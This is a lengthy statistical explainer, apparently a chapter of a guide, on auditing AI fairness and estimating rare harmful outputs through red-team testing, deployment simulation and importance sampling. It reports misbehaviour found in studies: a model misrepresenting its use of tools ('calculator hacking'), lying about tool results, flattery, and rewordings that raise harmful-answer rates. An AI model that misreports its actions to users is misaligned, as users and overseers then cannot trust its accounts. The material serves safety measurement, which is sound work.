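Suppose the small group's 40 records come from 30 graduates and 10 non-graduates. A follow-up survey shows that every graduate in the group stated their ethnicity, but only one in five non-graduates did. The screener selected 14 of the 30 graduates and 2 of the 10 non-graduates. The unweighted rate is 16/40, or 40%. Counting each non-graduate five times, to make up for those who didn't state their ethnicity, gives a weighted rate of (14 + 5 × 2)/(30 + 5 × 10), or 30%.

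The correction works only if people with the same recorded facts have the same selection rate whether or not they are in the data. Here, that must be true among graduates and separately among non-graduates. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". The auditor can't test it with the audit data alone, and it can fail badly. The Census Bureau's vaccination survey weighted its responses by education, race, age and sex, but its estimate of the vaccination rate was still off by 14 percentage points.

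Everyone must also have some chance of entering the sample, a condition called positivity or overlap. Selective labels often violate it. If the screener rejects everyone who scores below 60, no outcomes exist for them, and weighting cannot replace the missing data. The employer could solve this by interviewing a random tenth of rejected applicants and giving each a weight of 10.

As with oversampling, unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which is approximately

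(sum of weights)²/sum of squared weights

With 30 cases of weight 1 and 10 of weight 5, the effective sample size is 80²/(30 + 250), or about 23. The Wilson interval for the weighted rate is therefore about 15% to 50%. If one non-graduate had a weight of 50 instead of 5, the effective sample size would fall to about 6. Auditors sometimes cap the largest weights, which reduces the variance but brings back some of the selection bias.

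Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model that predicts each person's result from recorded facts:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average weighted error

The second term adds up weight × (actual result − predicted result) for the observed cases and divides by the number of people in the whole group. This resembles the correction for machine labels in the previous section. In large samples the estimate is correct if either the predictions or the entry probabilities are correct, so statisticians call it doubly robust. It still relies on the missing-at-random assumption, and with 40 cases the auditor may not be able to estimate either set of values well.

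### Bounds that assume less

An auditor who doesn't trust these assumptions can calculate the lowest and highest values that the missing data allow. If the 40 people are half of the group's applicants, the group's selection rate could be as low as 20% if the screener rejected all the others, or as high as 70% if it selected them all. The width of this range equals the share of people missing, so a larger sample narrows the range only if a smaller share is missing.

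Bounds on error rates can be even wider. In the selective-labels example, the auditor knows that 8 of the 16 selected people are qualified but not how many of the 24 rejected people are. The true positive rate is 8/(8 + k), where k is the number of rejected people who are qualified, so it could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. If the auditor can justify assuming that between an eighth and a quarter of rejected applicants are qualified, the range narrows to 57–73%. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) derives similar bounds on gaps in error rates when group membership is unknown.

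Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, calculated bounds for 14 common fairness datasets. Demographic parity was the most robust metric, and comparisons of positive predictive value were the most fragile. When the researchers allowed up to 5% of the population to be missing and up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong in the Adult income data, the upper bound on the equalized-odds gap reached the largest value the metric can take. This is a worst case, but it shows that an auditor may need further assumptions to reach any conclusion.

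Even a small share of missing data can make a small group's selection rate very uncertain. If 5% of all the screener's applicants (about 107 people) are missing from the data, all of them could belong to the small group, and its selection rate could then be anywhere from 11% to 84%.

Even wide bounds can sometimes settle a question. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study whether an alternative algorithm could be more accurate for both groups without increasing the demographic parity gap. In some cases they can construct a single alternative that meets both conditions whatever the missing outcomes are. Such alternatives matter under US employment law because an employer may be liable for rejecting a less discriminatory method that would serve its needs.

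### Equal performance and selection bias

Even when the data are representative, a fair model can perform better for one group than for another. Suppose a medical model calculates each patient's exact risk from their symptoms and flags anyone above 50%. In group A, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk. In group B, half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. The model flags 90% of the cases in group A but only 60% in group B, because group B's cases are harder to predict. Yet it treats patients with the same risk identically, and no model with the same information could predict better.

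Pfohl, Harris and colleagues make this argument in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), using causal graphs, which are diagrams of how group membership, recorded features and outcomes relate. The best possible predictor does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the settings they study. They recommend supplementing the usual comparison with a controlled one, which reweights the whole population so that its features match the group's. In the example, the model would also catch 60% of cases in a population weighted to resemble group B, so the difference in features explains the gap.

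The controlled comparison can't show that a model is good, because a poor model that ignores group membership could also perform equally across groups after this weighting. It also can't show whether the difference in features is itself unjust, for example because one group has had worse health care.

Selection bias can make both kinds of comparison invalid. The best predictor that uses recorded features and group membership will still give correct risks for the full population if entry into the data depends only on those variables, but it may not if entry depends on the outcome as well as the group. In one of the paper's simulations, people without the outcome entered the data 80% of the time, while people with it entered 50% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. Among people with a true risk of 50%, the outcome rate in the selected data is therefore 38% in the first group and 24%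 in the second. A model that learned these rates would look perfectly calibrated in an audit of the same data but would underestimate risk in the full population, especially in the second group.

The simulations generally agreed with the theory, including the predicted calibration errors under selection. Pfohl and colleagues also used Californian census data to predict income and enrolment in public health insurance. Differences in recorded features explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding each person's race and ethnicity to the model's inputs improved predictions for nearly every group. The smallest group had more than 8,000 people, so these results don't show how well the weighting would work for a group of 40. The researchers did not separate errors caused by limited data from those that even the best predictor would make, and left this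 to future work.

### Reporting both kinds of uncertainty

Auditors rarely know the entry probabilities exactly, so they should repeat the analysis with several plausible weights. Suppose the follow-up survey of the small group had few respondents, so the right weight for non-graduates could be anything from 1 to 8. The table shows how the screener's result changes across that range.

| Weight for non-graduates | Selection rate | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
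|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 | 26% to 55% |
| 3 | 33% | 30 | 19% to 51% |
| 5 (best guess) | 30% | 23 | 15% to 50% |
| 8 | 27% | 18 | 12% to 50% |

The auditor can report a best estimate of 30%, with a sampling interval of 15% to 50% and a plausible range for selection bias of 27% to 40%. Wastvedt and colleagues also combine sampling error and selection bias into one range by taking the lowest and highest limits of all the intervals, which here gives 12% to 55%. The auditor should publish the assumed weights and the reasons for them, because the plausible range depends entirely on that choice.

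Giving the two ranges separately shows what kind of data the auditor needs next. With 40 records, sampling error is the larger problem, and the verdict is "undecided" for every weight in the table. With 4,000 records and the same selection rates, each interval would extend only about 2 points either side of its estimate, but the estimates would still range from 27% to 40%. More records of the same kind would then help little, so the auditor should instead survey more of the applicants who left the ethnicity question blank.

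## Estimating a rare harm rate by direct testing

A chatbot may give a seriously harmful answer only once in 10,000 tries, so a test of a few hundred prompts usually finds none. As the first section showed, a model that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 61% chance of passing 500 tests in a row. An auditor who sees no failures in 500 tests still needs to know how high the harm rate could be.

### The rule of three

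The 95% upper bound is the harm rate p at which the chance of n clean tests in a row falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

The rule of three states that if n tests produce no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. With no harm in 500 tests, the data exclude only harm rates above about 0.6%, or 1 in 170. The rule is one-sided, like the compliance test, so the whole 5% error probability applies to the upper bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is higher, at about 3.7/n.

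The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 tests with no harm found, 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, seven are large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough to rule out 1 in 1,000.

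Comparing two models takes more tests than bounding the harm rate of one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

A plan that allows no failures will also reject many acceptable models. The table shows three plans for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, each with at most a 5% chance of passing a model exactly at the tolerance.

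| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

Under the first plan, a model ten times safer than it needs to be still fails the audit about a quarter of the time. The auditor has to choose the plan before testing. An auditor who starts with 30,000 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 47,500 has two chances to pass the model, which raises the risk of wrongly passing it from 5% to about 7.6%.

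### Rare inputs and repeated prompts

The 30,000 tests must all come from the kind of input the claim is about. Suppose the auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice about overdoses, and 0.1% of conversations concern overdoses. A uniform sample would have to include about 30 million conversations to contain 30,000 about overdoses. The auditor can avoid testing most of them by first using a classifier to pick out the relevant ones, but still needs about 30 million to search through. The bound then covers only conversations the classifier recognizes, which may exclude those where people describe an overdose in slang or another language.

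Test suites often reach a large size by rewording a smaller number of prompts. The clustered standard error from the third section can't account for this after a clean run, because it is zero when there are no failures. Kaur instead uses the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. With 25 variants of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 30,000 clean tests count as about 8,800 independent tests, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 1 to 3.4 in 10,000. A clean run provides no estimate of ρ, so the auditor has to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

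Audit reports also need to say what they counted. Kaur points to the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, so this is the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. Users would want the share of responses that are harmful, which nobody can calculate from the published numbers.

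### False alarms at low rates

The calculations so far assume that every output is labeled correctly. With 30,000 outputs or more, the grader is usually a model, and when the harm rate is low, most of the outputs it flags are false alarms, even if it is very accurate.

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000. In a million outputs, the grader flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 92% of its flags are false, and the measured harm rate is 10.9 per 10,000, about eleven times the true rate.

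In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content that users have viewed. They calculate that if 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. They therefore write their grading prompts mainly to reduce false positives. With a less accurate grader, most flags can be false even when the problem is more common. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for fabricated citations. If 2% of citations were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine.

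### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can work back from the flag rate to the harm rate. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags (its sensitivity), f the share of harmless outputs that it flags, and a the share of all outputs that it flags. Flags come from both kinds of output, so a = sp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

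p = (a − f)/(s − f)

In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or about 1 in 10,000. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in f changes the result a lot. Suppose the auditor estimates f from 10,000 outputs that people have checked and found harmless. The grader should wrongly flag about ten of them. If by chance it flags nine, the corrected harm rate is 2.1 in 10,000, and if it flags eleven, the corrected rate is below zero.

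Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes this uncertainty:

variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s − f)²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the grader labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs that people also labelled. If the grader labels a million outputs and its error rates are known exactly, the standard error is 0.37 in 10,000. If f is instead estimated from 10,000 harmless outputs, the standard error is 3.5 in 10,000, more than three times the harm rate. Reducing the contribution from f to 0.5 in 10,000 would take about half a million human labels. Sampling error in the estimate of s adds almost nothing, because its term is multiplied by p².

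The sensitivity itself matters much more, because the variance is divided by (s − f)², as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. A grader with the same false positive rate that caught only 20% of harms would make the standard error about 4.5 times as large.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the human-labelled set has a different mix of harmful and harmless outputs from the test data. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 200 outputs would almost certainly contain no harmful ones, but an auditor using Rogan–Gladen can add known examples. However, the grader's error rates must be the same in both sets, and they may differ if the known examples are unusually easy to recognize.

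When the corrected rate is negative, auditors usually report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this, and computes its intervals with a bootstrap that redraws both the data and the grader's error rates. Including uncertainty in the error rates matters here because a corrected rate of zero may mean only that the auditor overestimated f, the grader's false positive rate.

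### Checking the flags

It is often cheaper to have people read every flagged output. In the example there are about 1,090 flags, and careful readers would confirm 90 of them. This removes the false positives, so the auditor only has to allow for the harms that the grader missed:

harm rate = confirmed harms/(n × s)

That gives 90/(1,000,000 × 0.9), or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 0.1 in 10,000 if the sensitivity is known. If the auditor estimates the sensitivity from 40 known harmful outputs and the grader catches 36, the Wilson interval for the sensitivity is 77% to 96%. Across that interval, the estimated harm rate ranges from 0.9 to 1.2 in 10,000, before allowing for sampling error in the 90 confirmed harms.

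Reviewing only the flagged outputs can't reveal the harms a grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer transactions that detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of problem and flagged nothing in one batch. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover the true rate from a flag rate of zero. The paper concludes that such a result is uninformative, which is slightly too strong, because an auditor who knows the grader's sensitivity, s, can still bound the harm rate. With no flags in n outputs, the rule of three bounds the rate of harms the grader would catch at 3/n, so the bound for all harms is 3/(n × s). After 30,000 outputs with no flags, the bound is 1.1 in 10,000 for a grader that catches 90% of harms and 5 in 10,000 for one that catches 20%.

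### Prompts chosen to provoke failure

Many safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or selected because they were likely to make a model misbehave. One confirmed failure on such a prompt proves that the model can fail, which testers might never discover from 30,000 ordinary conversations. But the share of these prompts that cause a failure is a poor guide to how often users will meet the problem, because it depends on who chose the prompts and how.

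A model's harm rate can be much higher on difficult test prompts than in real use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in response to 21% of a set of prompts that had drawn misbehaviour from earlier models, but in 0.06% of its replies to ChatGPT users. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to the difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 0.035% to 0.020%.

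Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that attack success rates often can't support claims that one system is safer than another. For example, if an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who tries each prompt once will report a 1% success rate, while one who tries each prompt 100 times and counts it as a success if any try works will report 63%.

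A clean result on difficult prompts guarantees safety in ordinary use only if the prompts cover the situations in which the model fails. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison doesn't show how well the prompts represent real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use.

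When a skilled tester adapts each prompt to the last reply, the whole attempt is one test, however many prompts it includes. To interpret a failed attempt, the auditor needs to know how often the same procedure succeeds against unsafe models and against acceptable ones. In Kaur's example, a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. If it succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur recommends first trying the procedure on a model known to have the problem.

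An auditor can concentrate on risky cases and still estimate the overall harm rate by reweighting the results, as with oversampled groups. Pinterest's system is more likely to sample content with many views and a high risk score from another model. With the same number of labels, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. Dobi and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the risk score. When they gave it much more influence in a simulation, a few items carried almost all the weight, and the interval became 2.9 times as wide.

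### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to estimate before release how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, cut each one after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model labels the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each label is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels the new model's replies to real users, so the researchers can compare the forecast with the measured rate.

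The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. It left out business customers, the coding product and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

Some behaviours never appeared in a sample, which was a problem because the researchers measured errors as ratios, and a ratio to zero is undefined. They therefore replaced each rate K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1), the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior. Zero cases in 200,000 replies then become 0.25 per 100,000. This value is convenient for calculating ratios, but the data are also consistent with a rate six times as high, since the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 per 100,000.

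The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies. They had about 700,000 real conversations to search after release, for which the rule of three gives a bound of 0.0004%. Their threshold is nearly seven times higher because they didn't expect an automated search to notice a behaviour that occurred only once. They assumed that the search would find any behaviour that occurred at least ten times, and allowed a total error risk of 5% across up to ten new behaviours, or 0.5% for each. A behaviour at the threshold would occur about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples.

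The search found nothing new, as predicted. But that result depends on the assumption that the search never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases. The evidence for this assumption is one earlier success, in which the search found "calculator hacking" in a simulated release of GPT-5.1. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

### How good the forecasts were

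OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecasts with the rates after release for 60 combinations of behaviour and model. The two correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and the typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the behaviours differ so much in frequency. For GPT-5.4 they ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so the forecasts could be wrong by a factor of two for every behaviour and still correlate well with the actual rates.

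A harder test compares the simulation's forecasts with the assumption that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of cases. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than this assumption for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation had smaller errors for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them, and nobody can identify them until after release.

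The simulation also did better than forecasts from the difficult prompts for six of the nine behaviours that both covered. The p-value was 0.047, but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March and replaced them in April, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

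### Sampling error and simulation error

The largest error was for calculator hacking, which the simulation forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2. Chance cannot explain the difference, because the forecast came from roughly three cases in about 200,000 replayed conversations, which gives a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Any difference between the replayed and actual rates, beyond sampling error, must come from the simulated environment, such as web tools that respond differently. To measure the effect of changes in what users ask, they also compared replays that began with the older model's conversations to replays that began with GPT-5.4's. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been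 a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

Replaying more conversations would not have fixed this, just as collecting more unrepresentative records doesn't remove selection bias. The researchers think the main cause was a difference between their software and the software that runs ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because a replayed model can't safely edit real files or send real messages. In a separate study of coding sessions, another model simulated the tools' responses. When the simulating model had access to the original session and files, among other aids, a judge model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

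The comparison can't reveal grader error, because the same graders labelled the replayed and the real replies. If a grader wrongly flagged 10 in every 100,000 harmless replies, this would add about 10 per 100,000 to both rates, and the forecast would look accurate even if the behaviour never occurred.

### Testing with public conversations

Outside auditors can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

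Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They note that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations, which is the rule of three in reverse. Forecast errors for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about tool results, were about 37 times as large as for other behaviours, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools. An outside auditor can therefore use WildChat to estimate common failures in ordinary chat, but not to certify a model that acts on a user's behalf.

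Even private datasets are too small to measure some rare harms directly. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it, so estimating its rate requires the indirect methods in the next section.

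## Estimating harms too rare to observe directly

If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in ten million conversations, every prompt might carry the same one-in-ten-million chance, or one prompt in 100,000 might draw a harmful answer 1% of the time. The auditor therefore has two quantities to estimate. A prompt's harm probability is the chance that the model's answer to that prompt is harmful. The harm rate is the average of these probabilities over the prompts that users send. The harm probability measures what a persistent user could get by asking the same question repeatedly, and the harm rate measures how much harm the chatbot does overall.

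### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by drawing from a source in which the event is common and then correcting for the difference. For a prompt's harm probability, the source is usually an altered version of the same model that gives harmful answers more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the audited model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the source gives it. With k answers drawn from the source,

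estimated harm probability = (1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers

The weight p(x)/q(x) corrects for drawing answers from the source instead of the audited model. If the source gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the audited model does, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/1,000.

Suppose the audited model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and the source does so half the time, giving the same harmful answers in the same relative proportions. Each harmful answer from the source then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 draws the auditor would expect 250 harmful answers, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. To get the same precision by sampling the audited model directly, the auditor would need five million answers.

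Real sources save far less because the weights vary. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the source's probability is 2% higher at each of 300 tokens, its probability for the whole answer is 380 times as high.

### When a low estimate is wrong

Suppose the audited model gives two kinds of harmful answers to the prompt. Kind A appears 2 times in 100,000 answers and kind B 8 times, so the true harm probability is 10 in 100,000. The table shows what happens with 500 draws from three sources, all of which answer harmfully half the time.

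| Source gives A | Source gives B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Estimate per 100,000 (truth: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | About 10 |
| 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.00004 | 0.08 | About 2 in 61% of runs, about 18 or more in the rest |
| 50% | 0% | 0.00004 | None | About 2 in every run |

The second source gives the right estimate on average, but in 61% of runs it never produces a B and the estimate is a fifth of the true rate. The harmful answers in such a run all have the same tiny weight, so the ordinary 95% interval is about 1.8 to 2.2 per 100,000, which looks very precise. With the third source, more draws only make the wrong estimate more precise. The method is valid only if the source can produce every harmful answer that the audited model can.

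An auditor can check the estimate by calculating the effective sample size of the harmful draws, using the earlier formula for unequal weights. If the second source produces 250 As and one B, the effective sample size is about 1.3, and the single B supplies 89% of the estimate. The average weight over all draws, including the harmless ones, should also be close to 1. A value far from 1 means the source and the audited model differ too much.

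Both checks miss the error in the runs that are falsely reassuring. If no B appears, the effective sample size is about 250, and the average weight is still close to 1 because B makes up so little of the audited model's output. Taking a tenth of the draws from the audited model itself makes every answer possible again, but with the third source, a set of 500 draws would still include a B only 0.4% of the time. The auditor therefore also needs to try several sources and compare the result with direct samples. If the harm probability were 2 in 100,000, 50,000 direct answers would contain about one harmful answer. Finding five, the number expected at the true rate, would show that the estimate was too low.

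### A test on five open models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried importance sampling on 313 harmful requests and five small models with public weights (the numbers that make up a model). They first collected 10,000 direct answers to each request and had another language model grade them.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
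|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both the number of tries and how the model chose its words. In the single try, the model always chose the most likely next token, while the 10,000 answers were sampled randomly. The second column isn't a harm rate because its values rise with the number of tries, as an attack success rate does.

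Such a measure is very sensitive to grader error. If a grader wrongly flags an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one answer in a set of 10,000 harmless ones. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can be wrong. But for 82% of the requests put to Olmo-3-7B, it flagged none of the 10,000 answers, so its false positive rate on that model's answers was probably no more than about 1 in 50,000. Unless it made many more mistakes on the other models' answers, false positives can't explain most of the increase.

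The researchers then drew 1,000 answers to each request from a version of each model altered to make harmful answers more common. The weighted estimates mostly agreed with the direct ones, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match them. It could estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws. Making the altered model more extreme produced more harmful answers but did not always help, because the model also became less like the audited one, which made the weights more uneven.

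The comparison left out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct tries. The rule of three gives only a probable upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the harm probability of each of those requests, so the comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion. Among the remaining requests, the direct estimates are also unreliable near the bottom of the range. A request with a harm probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 tries, and when it does, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high.

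Angell and colleagues also used the method on harmless prompts, to measure how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts. They used 20 prompts for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

### From one prompt to many

A precise harm probability for one prompt is a poor guide to the harm rate, because small changes in wording can change that probability greatly. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more dangerous. The harm probability often changed by several factors of ten. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02% to 45% under the worst rewording.

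The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be an overestimate (the winner's curse), so the researchers checked the chosen rewordings by sampling answers directly. They collected 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings, so the differences were mostly real.

To estimate the harm rate, an auditor could draw prompts at random from real use, estimate each one's harm probability and take the average. Importance sampling makes each estimate more precise but, like collecting repeated responses, doesn't reduce the variance between prompts. If only one prompt in 1,000 can lead to a harmful answer, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none.

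Angell and colleagues also predicted how dangerous the worst of n new prompts would be. If a share F of prompts have a harm probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests, and the predictions matched the other 70% well. But both parts contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the match is little evidence that the predictions would hold for new topics. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the auditor has already found, because above the highest harm probability in the test set, the estimate of F is 1 and the predicted risk is zero.

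### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate beyond the worst test prompt using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. They estimate the harm probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that among the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

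The assumption means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest harm probability by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth most dangerous has a harm probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous 10⁻⁴. The tenth most dangerous approximates the worst of 100 prompts, so a tenfold increase shrank the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. For the worst of 10,000 prompts, the forecast exponent is two thirds of 4, or 2.67, which gives a probability of 0.2%. For the worst of 100,000 it is 1.78, or 1.7%. So even when no prompt in the test was likely to produce a harmful answer, the method can forecast that a larger set will contain prompts that would produce one after a few dozen tries.

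The forecast depends heavily on a few observations. If the worst test prompt had a harm probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, the same calculation would give 0.27% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, about a sixth of the first forecast. Fitting the line to ten scores reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts. In 72% of cases they were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Underestimates are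 the more dangerous error, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

They also forecast how many prompts would exceed a high threshold, such as a 50% harm probability, when few or none of the test prompts did. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with at least 2,000 for the simpler method. Their third forecast was the chance that the model would give at least one harmful answer if it answered every prompt once. With 1,000 test prompts, this forecast was wrong by a factor of 20 on average.

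Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model's output probabilities. But harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the highest harm probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

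Jones and colleagues' forecasts cover at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They expect the method to extend to billions, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the trend stays linear that far. They also always drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution. In real use, the distribution changes as users find new uses for a model and attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

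Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate across models instead of across numbers of prompts. They blend a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a less safe version of it in varying proportions and measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly linearly as the blend approaches the original model, so they extend the line to estimate the original's rate.

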